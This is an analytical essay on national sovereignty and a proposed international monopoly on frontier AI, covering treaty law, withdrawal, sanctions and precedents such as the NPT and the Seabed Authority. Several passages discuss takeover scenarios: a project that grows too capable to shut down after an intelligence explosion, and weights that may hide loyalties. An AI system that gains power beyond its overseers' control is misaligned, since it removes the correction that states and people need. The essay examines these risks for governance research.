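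Citizens would lose the power to decide by election whether their own country built frontier AI, and on what conditions. Under MacAskill's plan, American voters would keep much of this power through their government's majority stake, while voters elsewhere would have only a small share of control.

### Consent to a treaty

The usual legal reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany. The court denied that a state abandons its sovereignty by promising to do or not do something, and called the right to make such promises "an attribute of State sovereignty".

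But Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, under threat of invasion. The law is stricter now. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. A group of developing countries wanted the same rule for economic and political pressure, but the conference settled for a declaration condemning such pressure. So a state that joined an AI monopoly only because it could not otherwise buy chips would probably have given valid consent. It would still have its legal sovereignty, but its lack of practical sovereignty would have left it little choice.

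Supporters of a monopoly can also reply that most states have no frontier developer to give up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, which leaves the other 190 or so countries with an average of less than 0.1 percent each.

However, a promise can outlast the circumstances in which a state made it. India had no nuclear weapons in 1968 but refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device six years later. A country that cannot afford to develop frontier AI today may also want to keep the option of doing so later, especially since better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. How much it gives up by signing depends partly on whether it can later leave.

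### Relying on others for defence

If frontier AI can determine who wins wars, a state that depends on others for it also depends on them for its survival. Ukraine's experience makes governments wary of this. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

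Ukraine never had full operational control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But its case shows that a promise offers little protection if the other signatories will not fight to enforce it.

The American government makes a similar argument about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that believes this will not merge those laboratories into a body it does not control.

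One reply is that most states already rely on others for decisive weapons. More than 180 countries have promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and some of them, including Germany and Japan, rely on American protection. A ban on frontier development would also apply to a state's enemies, and the monopoly could supply all its members with AI for defence.

These replies work better for Germany and Japan than for the United States or China, which already have nuclear weapons and strong AI companies. Even a small ally would have to trust the monopoly more than it trusts a supplier of ordinary weapons. An air force can take a foreign missile apart, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and reliably rule out a hidden loyalty to whoever trained it.

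### Economic dependence

A country that runs its hospitals, banks and factories on foreign AI gives the supplier a way to put pressure on it. This became a practical concern for Europe in June 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that an American government directive forced Anthropic to take two of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* describes the move as a restriction on access for foreign nationals and reports that it increased European worries about dependence on American technology. According to the trade publication Capacity, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist".

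The dispute supports both sides of the argument. It shows that even without an international monopoly, a country can lose access to important models overnight because of a decision in which it has no vote. If the models had belonged to an international body, European governments would have had some say. But in June they could still turn to OpenAI, Google, the French company Mistral or a Chinese open-weight model. If a monopoly cut them off, they would have no other lawful source of frontier AI.

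The treaty could guarantee members a supply of AI, and nuclear power offers a precedent. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot get reactor fuel for political reasons. An AI monopoly could place copies of an older model in several countries, so that any member it cut off would fall back a year or two instead of losing AI altogether. This would reduce the pressure the monopoly could exert. But a country that gained control of the weights could train away the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, whereas uranium is used up. Since the monopoly would be founded to keep dangerous AI under control, it might be willing to store only models that nobody considered dangerous.

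### Controlling and dependent states

Sovereign states are equal in law, but an AI monopoly would divide them into those that controlled frontier AI and those that had to ask for access to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar division in 1968, which Indian officials later called "nuclear apartheid". It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons.

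Some current plans for AI would create similar ranks among countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told G7 leaders in June that cooperation should include structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. The proposed coalition would have a leader, partners and outsiders, though it would not be a monopoly.

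Supporters of an unequal monopoly can point out that AI is already very unequal. Togo has no vote at OpenAI, and MacAskill's plan would give it a small part of the profits. Forethought also concludes that giving every country a share of control might increase the risk of authoritarian rule, which is a democratic reason for leaving many countries out. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

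The survey is a weak reason for denying people a voice. Nearly a third of people in the likely member countries also liked the idea of authoritarian rule, and nobody proposes to take away their votes. People can support a strong leader at home without wanting one to rule the world. A better reason for a small founding group is MacAskill's point that a larger one may not be feasible, but this would not make the arrangement fair to the countries left out.

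### Citizens' right to govern themselves

In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court had to decide how much power the country could transfer to the European Union without making its own elections meaningless. It accepted the Treaty of Lisbon, but held that national voters must keep substantial control over criminal law, the use of force by the police and the army, basic decisions on taxing and spending, social welfare, and cultural matters such as schools and religion.

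MacAskill would make Germany a founding member of his proposed monopoly. A ban on large training runs would barely affect the areas on the court's list. But if the police, tax authorities and schools came to depend on the monopoly's models, the model specification could affect all three, and no German election could change that specification. The democratic objection therefore becomes stronger as people use AI for more things, even if the monopoly gains no new legal powers.

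However, citizens already have very little control over frontier AI. A German voter has no more influence over OpenAI's board than over the White House. Even a small vote on the monopoly's board, cast by a minister, would be an improvement. But it would be a weak form of self-government, because the German government could lose every vote on a specification and still have to accept the result.

Governments can do a good deal on their own. In *Statement* (September 2026), Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of development, and keep companies that ignore basic safety requirements out of its market. A national parliament could pass all of these laws, and a later parliament could repeal them. But only a country with a frontier laboratory can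 directly halt that laboratory's work. If Norway banned an American model, Norwegians would lose access to it and the American company would lose a small market, but the company could still train its next model.

### If someone else builds superintelligence first

The arguments so far depend on a state keeping its sovereignty if it stays out, which it might not do in Forethought's scenario of an intelligence explosion. If the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other state, a country might lose its sovereignty to a foreign company or government without signing anything. Joining a shared project would then be a way to keep some influence.

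Some legislators already treat foreign superintelligence as a threat to national security. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that Canadian MPs and senators from several parties have called for Canadians to be protected from the development of superintelligence "at home and abroad". They want Canada to negotiate a verified international ban, which would address the threat without creating a sole developer.

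One can set out the choice roughly as follows. Let *p* be the chance that some other project comes to dominate the country if there is no monopoly, and *q* the chance that the monopoly itself does so after the country joins. Let *c* be the share of its sovereignty that the country gives up immediately by joining. If domination would end its sovereignty altogether, joining preserves more sovereignty on average when

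(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose that a country loses 5 percent by joining and that the monopoly has a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyrant. The left side is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the country should join only if *p* is above 24 percent. If good safeguards reduce *q* to 5 percent, it should join if *p* is above about 10 percent. Nobody can measure these numbers, but the formula shows how the decision depends on the chance of an intelligence explosion. If an explosion is very unlikely, *p* and *q* are both close to zero, and the country would accept that loss for almost no benefit. If an explosion is likely, the decision depends on whether the monopoly would be safer than whoever would otherwise win.

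The argument is probably strongest for middle-sized democracies such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, which are unlikely to win the race alone and could expect a place on the board. It is much weaker for a country that the founders would exclude, because the monopoly itself might come to dominate that country. For a country that expects to win, the same reasoning supports racing. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot", according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026). If he believes that, he has little reason to share control as a way to avoid defeat.

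### Where governments stand

The United States has repeatedly rejected international authority over AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* replied that effective global governance of AI was about as far from reality as it could be, since the president of one of the two AI superpowers rejected the idea.

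Kratsios repeated the position at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, adding that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he now calls "super intelligence". But he also said that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He objects to foreign control of American companies but is willing for Washington to control them.

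Trump also makes agreements with China. Three days after the speech, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement. Both governments can make such promises without recognising any authority above them.

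China has founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European readers. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

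The Chinese organisation's priorities are training people, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. It also promises to respect national sovereignty. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the organisation's standards or end up adopting Chinese ones. A country that adopted Chinese standards could lose some practical sovereignty while keeping all of its legal rights.

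A group of mostly Western leaders wants stronger international supervision of AI. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes contacts between the leaders of Norway, Canada, France and Finland. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

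On 21 September, Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed this version, along with the president of the European Commission. Three of the signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also belong to the Chinese organisation. France did not sign, although it had arranged a Security Council session on AI for the same week. The United States and China did not support the call, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

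On 9 November France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a further declaration, the Paris Call, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the version on the Prime Minister of Canada's site, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise common evaluation methods and agree to publish results that are not sensitive. Developers would meet safety standards under the oversight of "competent national authorities". The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word from the same sentence. This may be only a drafting difference, but verification is the part most likely to require foreign inspectors.

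None of these governments has proposed a joint monopoly. Under the September call, an international institution might examine an American company's model, and states might meet to discuss it, but the company would still own the weights and its rivals could still train their own models. A country would have to accept some outside scrutiny and perhaps some delay, whereas under a joint monopoly it would lose the right to build at all. Signatories of the Paris Call and supporters of a sole developer both want international cooperation on AI safety, but the Paris Call states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" does not distinguish between supervision and monopoly.

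### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

The best-known critic of AI safety as a route to world government is Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal and Palantir. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he accepted that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI pose real dangers. But he thought people who worried about them should also worry about a "one-world totalitarian state", because they usually propose world government as the solution. He argued that a world government would have to control all the computers and "log every single keystroke" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

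Thiel puts the argument in Christian terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before its end. Thiel points out that older novels about the Antichrist never properly explain how he gains this power, except by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks a modern Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Frightened people would then give him the power to stop dangerous science. Thiel contrasts this with the older fear of an evil scientist who takes over the world with a machine. He also thinks that technological progress has largely stalled since about 1970, and that a world state would make the stagnation permanent.

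One can reject the theology and still take the political argument seriously. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses how civilisation could survive a technology that let small groups destroy it. Two of its main answers are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and it describes a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now, and warns that it could help a tyrant. A monopoly would also need to keep lowering its compute thresholds, so inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller groups of chips, which gives some support to Thiel's fear.

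But even the strict *International Agreement* rejects the monitoring of home computers, and most proposals for AI safety are far milder. A rule that a company must let outsiders test its model before release does not require anyone to log keystrokes. Thiel could answer that each new emergency would justify a little more control, and mission creep gives some support to this worry. Limiting what the authority may inspect, and barring it from changing that limit by itself, would address the worry better than refusing to regulate anything.

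Thiel borrows the title of a 1946 book and film by American atomic scientists, *One World or None*, to describe the choice people offer between world government and destruction. The scientists have been wrong so far, since the world has gone eighty years without either a world government or a nuclear war, partly because of treaties, inspections and deterrence, and partly through luck. Their mistake counts against the view that only a world government can make AI safe, but it also weakens the idea that international control must end in a world state.

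Douthat raised a more personal objection, suggesting that an Antichrist who wanted to control the world would probably use the surveillance and military technology in which Thiel invests. Thiel replied that he did not think he was doing that. Faster development could also produce the world state he fears, if the winner of the race gained a decisive strategic advantage. Thiel probably doubts this, because he told Douthat that AI was roughly as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s. If he is right, a monopoly on AI would not by itself be enough to rule the world, and the danger would come mainly from the surveillance used to enforce the monopoly.

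Dean Ball, a policy researcher, shares some of Thiel's distrust of central control but does not reject regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that nobody could achieve absolute control over AI development, because software is easy to copy and algorithms improve quickly. Ball would settle for "a modicum of order". Governments would authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers, and developers who chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. A tyrant would have no central authority to capture, but the system would have no power over developers who did not join.

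## Withdrawal, expiry and states that stay out

A monopoly could not let states ignore its ban the way a developer could ignore Ball's private certifiers, because one outsider with enough chips could restart the race. The founders would therefore have to decide whether members could leave, whether the arrangement would end on a fixed date, and how to treat states that never joined.

If leaving is easy, a member can join for a few years, then leave with trained engineers, the chips on its territory and perhaps a copy of the weights. The other members would expect this and share less from the start. If leaving is impossible, the body is as permanent as a state, and a government that came to hate its decisions would still be bound by them, much as a citizen is bound by a law they hate.

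Exit rights also affect who joins. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the theory that a withdrawal clause works as insurance, since a state can leave if other members do or if circumstances change. A long notice period then protects everyone against a member that leaves suddenly to gain an advantage. But unlike a state leaving an environmental treaty, a state leaving an AI project might take the main product with it.

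### The law on leaving a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that does not mention leaving, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state leaving under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

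MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no withdrawal clause, so Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. The omission matters more than in most treaties because members with two thirds of the votes can amend this one. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. A member could therefore vote against an amendment, be bound by it anyway, and have no clear right to leave. MacAskill may not have intended this, and one extra sentence in the draft would fix it.

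Powerful states can secure a right to withdraw even when a treaty doesn't provide one. The constitution of the World Health Organization does not mention withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, and the other members accepted this. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later. The Senate might well demand a similar reservation before it approved a treaty creating an AI monopoly, and the other founders would find it hard to refuse.

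Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use this argument if its own breach caused the change. Courts rarely accept it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project with Czechoslovakia, even though communism had collapsed in both countries and Czechoslovakia had split in two. Members of an AI monopoly would have an even weaker case if AGI transformed the world economy, because they would have founded the body expecting that it might.

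Serious cheating gives members a better legal reason to stop complying. Under Article 60, if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend its own obligations. If the United States seized the project's data centres, Japan could lawfully start its own frontier training runs the next day, though it would still need the chips.

A state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, as *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) notes. A member that copied the model weights and then resigned would still have broken the treaty, although the other members might have no way to get the weights back.

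### Extraordinary events and North Korea

Arms-control treaties usually allow withdrawal in an emergency. The best-known clause is Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are, but the state itself judges whether they are serious enough.

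North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not specify whether a state can suspend one for a decade. Many governments, including the US government, have never recognised the withdrawal.

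The legal dispute has had little practical effect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions. In 2002 the United States used a similar clause to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without legal trouble, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

### Finke's study of exit from AI agreements

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most detailed work on how an AI agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used in training, while a few weaker states outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. He surveys earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none specifies a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had served its purpose.

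Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition should be met only when people have adequately dealt with the risks. The next are preserving national sovereignty, verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met) and precedent in earlier treaties. He admits that this order depends on how seriously governments take the danger. If they feared AI more, they would care less about the last three criteria.

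| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

No condition does well on all four, so Finke combines several. The cap would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should be enough to raise the cap, and its proposals would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the proposals, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. The fixed period is thus mainly meant to allow time to develop a more accurate test. Finke acknowledges that it also lets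 developers who expect the cap to end spend the last year preparing to race.

A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this number on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of any frontier data centre took about four. A member that gave notice at once would therefore be free of the cap by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*.

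A short notice period lets members respond sooner to an outsider, but gives them less time to prepare for another member's departure. If members had to give twelve months' notice, an outsider that built its data centre in four months would have an eight-month start on any member that wanted to respond. If they had to give four months' notice, the remaining members would have only that long to persuade a departing one to stay, or to prepare for its first large training run. Finke's choice therefore depends on outsiders being a real threat, and he would have no withdrawal clause at all if none of them could build frontier AI.

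### Leaving a shared developer

Finke studies a cap on training. Each country keeps its own companies, chips and models under the cap, so a country that leaves takes only what it already had. Under a monopoly, what a departing country can take depends on what it hosts.

Suppose a monopoly begins with training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit for everyone else, and increases them 3.7-fold each year. After five years its largest run is about 700 times the limit (3.7⁵ ≈ 693). New Zealand could lawfully withdraw and be no closer to the frontier, whereas the United States would already be there if it left with half the data centres, the contractors' engineers and a copy of the weights.

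The same exit clause would therefore give these two members very different amounts of power. A member that can leave with little harm to itself can threaten to do so whenever it is about to lose a vote, and the others have to take the threat seriously. A right to withdraw might mostly increase the influence of the largest state, even though it looks like a protection for small ones.

The notice period for withdrawal also works differently when the members share a developer. Under a cap, the departing state waits for the period to end, but in a shared project its engineers would spend that time working inside the laboratory, with an obvious reason to copy what they could. The other members could shut them out as soon as notice arrived, but a government that expected this would copy the weights before giving notice.

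States have divided up shared technology before. When Britain left Euratom, the two sides agreed to end Euratom's ownership of the nuclear material in Britain's civil industry. Inspectors could count that material, but nobody can count copies of a model's weights in the same way. A departing state could return the weights and promise that it had kept no copies, and the other states would have to trust that promise.

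A treaty could instead keep some obligations in force after a member left. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let a state leave after extraordinary events, with twelve months' notice. During that year, the state would have to destroy or hand over every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it.

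To leave, South Korea would have to dismantle one of its largest industries. A state that left the organisation would still be bound by the ban and would lose whatever say it had in how the ban worked. The paper acknowledges that it has not readily found historical precedents for such strict conditions, but defends them by arguing that one departure could lead others to leave and race too.

A ban of this kind might eventually turn into a monopoly. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. Finke considers the same condition and warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single state. He adds that a country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out of the project if the agreement could end only once that country had joined.

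### End dates and who could enforce them

An end date avoids some of the trouble with individual withdrawal, because everyone's obligations end together. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would have to replace the interim terms within five years of developing AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. In their note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that nobody can design a good post-AGI world government in advance, and that people will do much better with more time to think and help from advanced AI.

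The five years start when AGI arrives, and if necessary an expert committee would decide when that was. Members who liked the interim terms would have a reason to appoint experts who were cautious about declaring AGI. The draft's definition of AGI also sets a high bar. A system could speed up AI research enormously and still not qualify because it was worse at plumbing than a good plumber, so an intelligence explosion might be well under way before the five years began.

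The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. The original Intelsat missed its deadline. Its members had hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but the interim rules continued until 1973. If the AI project's interim rules also continued, the United States would keep its 52 percent and could wait as long as it liked. If the project's authority lapsed instead, the United States would be in the best position to carry on alone. Either outcome gives it less reason to compromise than the others have. A better default might be one that every member disliked, such as a halt to all new training runs until they agreed.

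A missed deadline would matter less if someone could make the project stop. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa had to leave, but it stayed until 1990. South Africa was a medium-sized country under growing international pressure, and an AI project might be much stronger. Forethought writes that after a large enough intelligence explosion, giving power back would be "the project's choice".

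So the length of the interim period matters a great deal. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, a project becomes about 11 times as capable in the first year after AGI and about 145,000 times as capable in five. States that might be able to shut it down after one year could be unable to after five. But MacAskill and Hadshar want to wait so that states can negotiate with more help from advanced AI and more experience of living with it, and a short period would give them less of both. The founders could reduce the risk of a long period by agreeing not to scale the project beyond AGI until they had settled the permanent terms.

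### Rewards and exclusion

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it. The monopoly would therefore have to persuade outside states to obey its ban, or penalize those that refuse.

MacAskill's draft begins with rewards for countries that stay outside the project. Such a country is "in good standing" if it trains no large models without permission and does not attack members. It can then buy access to the project's models, trade in the products they make possible, and receive a share of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It cannot buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as H100s or better. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so this would deny outsiders most of the hardware that matters.

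Many states could find the money alone hard to refuse. Suppose the project earned $11 trillion a year and about 190 countries shared the 10 percent reserved for those in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. Togo would receive about $3.5 billion, roughly a third of its present GDP, and India about $100 billion, between 2 and 3 percent of its GDP. Small, poor countries would gain the most relative to GDP, which would also make them the most dependent on the project's approval.

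However, the project would have no large profits to share in its first years, when its lead would be small and outsiders would have the best chance of catching up. During those years, it would have to rely on promises and the threat of exclusion.

Under the draft, countries that lose their good standing are "cut out of any AI-related trade". In 2026 that would be a painful but limited sanction. Once AI did most of the world's work, nearly all trade would be AI-related, and the sanction would amount to a blockade without any change to the draft.

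Exclusion works much better if the United States and China are both inside the monopoly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A monopoly that included both would therefore have time to pressure a holdout. MacAskill's founding group does not include China. China would then be the most dangerous holdout and also the hardest to cut off from chips, because it has its own chip industry and a large domestic market.

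### The Seabed Authority and the United States

The International Seabed Authority shows what can happen when the most powerful state stays out. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declares the seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may mine it without the Authority's permission. The Convention created the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority. A company applying for a site had to propose two of equal value, so that the Authority could keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The original terms required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states to help pay for its first mine.

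The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for a seabed Authority that would license mining companies and also compete with them through its own mining arm, the Enterprise. That is fairly close to a sole AI developer that can approve or refuse other people's training runs. President Reagan refused to sign the Convention. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, and to a rule under which later amendments could bind the United States without its consent. In 1994 the other states gave way on most of this. They dropped the compulsory transfers and the subsidies, required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The American government signed the new terms, but the Senate never approved the Convention.

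The Authority now has about 170 members but very little mining to govern, and the Enterprise has never mined anything. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reports that the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but was still negotiating its long-delayed rules for commercial mining in July. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now.

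The United States is preparing to issue its own permits for seabed exploration and mining under a 1980 law. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that one company cleared an early stage of the process in June. By September the US ocean agency, NOAA, had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, and environmental groups had sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026 on whether it may explore and mine, according to *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026).

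The Metals Company is Canadian, and Canada belongs to the Authority. But the company applied through an American subsidiary, so the United States, which has not joined, is offering a business from a member state a way around the rules. An AI company that disliked a monopoly could do the same if any country with enough chips and electricity stayed outside it.

The other members of the Authority have protested, but none has tried to stop the Americans by force. They can tolerate some American mining because a small amount of metal does not threaten anyone's survival. If a holdout were close to building superintelligence, the members would have a much stronger reason to act. But the states most able to build it, the United States and China, would also be the hardest to coerce.

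### Sanctions and force

The International Agreement sets out in unusual detail how far members might go to stop AI development elsewhere. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they must help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outside development. They would normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres.

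The draft allows an attack only if it is necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain the attack's purpose and state what would end the attack. The attacker may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The draft argues that it only makes explicit what states already do, citing the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The legal case for using force against a state that stays out relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers doubt that this covers a threat still years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Members can promise not to treat one another's attacks as aggression, but that promise does not bind the state under attack.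 The Security Council could lawfully authorise force if no permanent member vetoed it.

The executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, would review each attack afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil by mistake, it could veto any finding against itself.

The rules also make it easy to accuse an outsider. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. The paper estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much to train R1, released in January 2025. A country outside the agreement that repeated that training run would be assumed to be pursuing superintelligence, whatever it wanted the model for.

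### When pressure becomes rule

The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether refusing leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. By this test, a share of the monopoly's profits is an offer, because a country that turns it down still has what it had before. Refusing to sell a country chips that it could have bought last year is a threat. An offer can become a threat over time. If a country's hospitals have used the monopoly's AI for ten years and it has let its own industry disappear, a cut-off would leave it far worse off than if it had never accepted the offer.

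Seriously threatening a state does not amount to governing it. The United States has kept Cuba under an embargo for more than sixty years but does not rule it. Pressure on outsiders becomes rule when they must obey a standing command they never accepted, its issuers also decide who has broken it, and disobedience reliably fails. North Korea defied the Security Council and kept its bombs, so the Council did not rule it on this matter.

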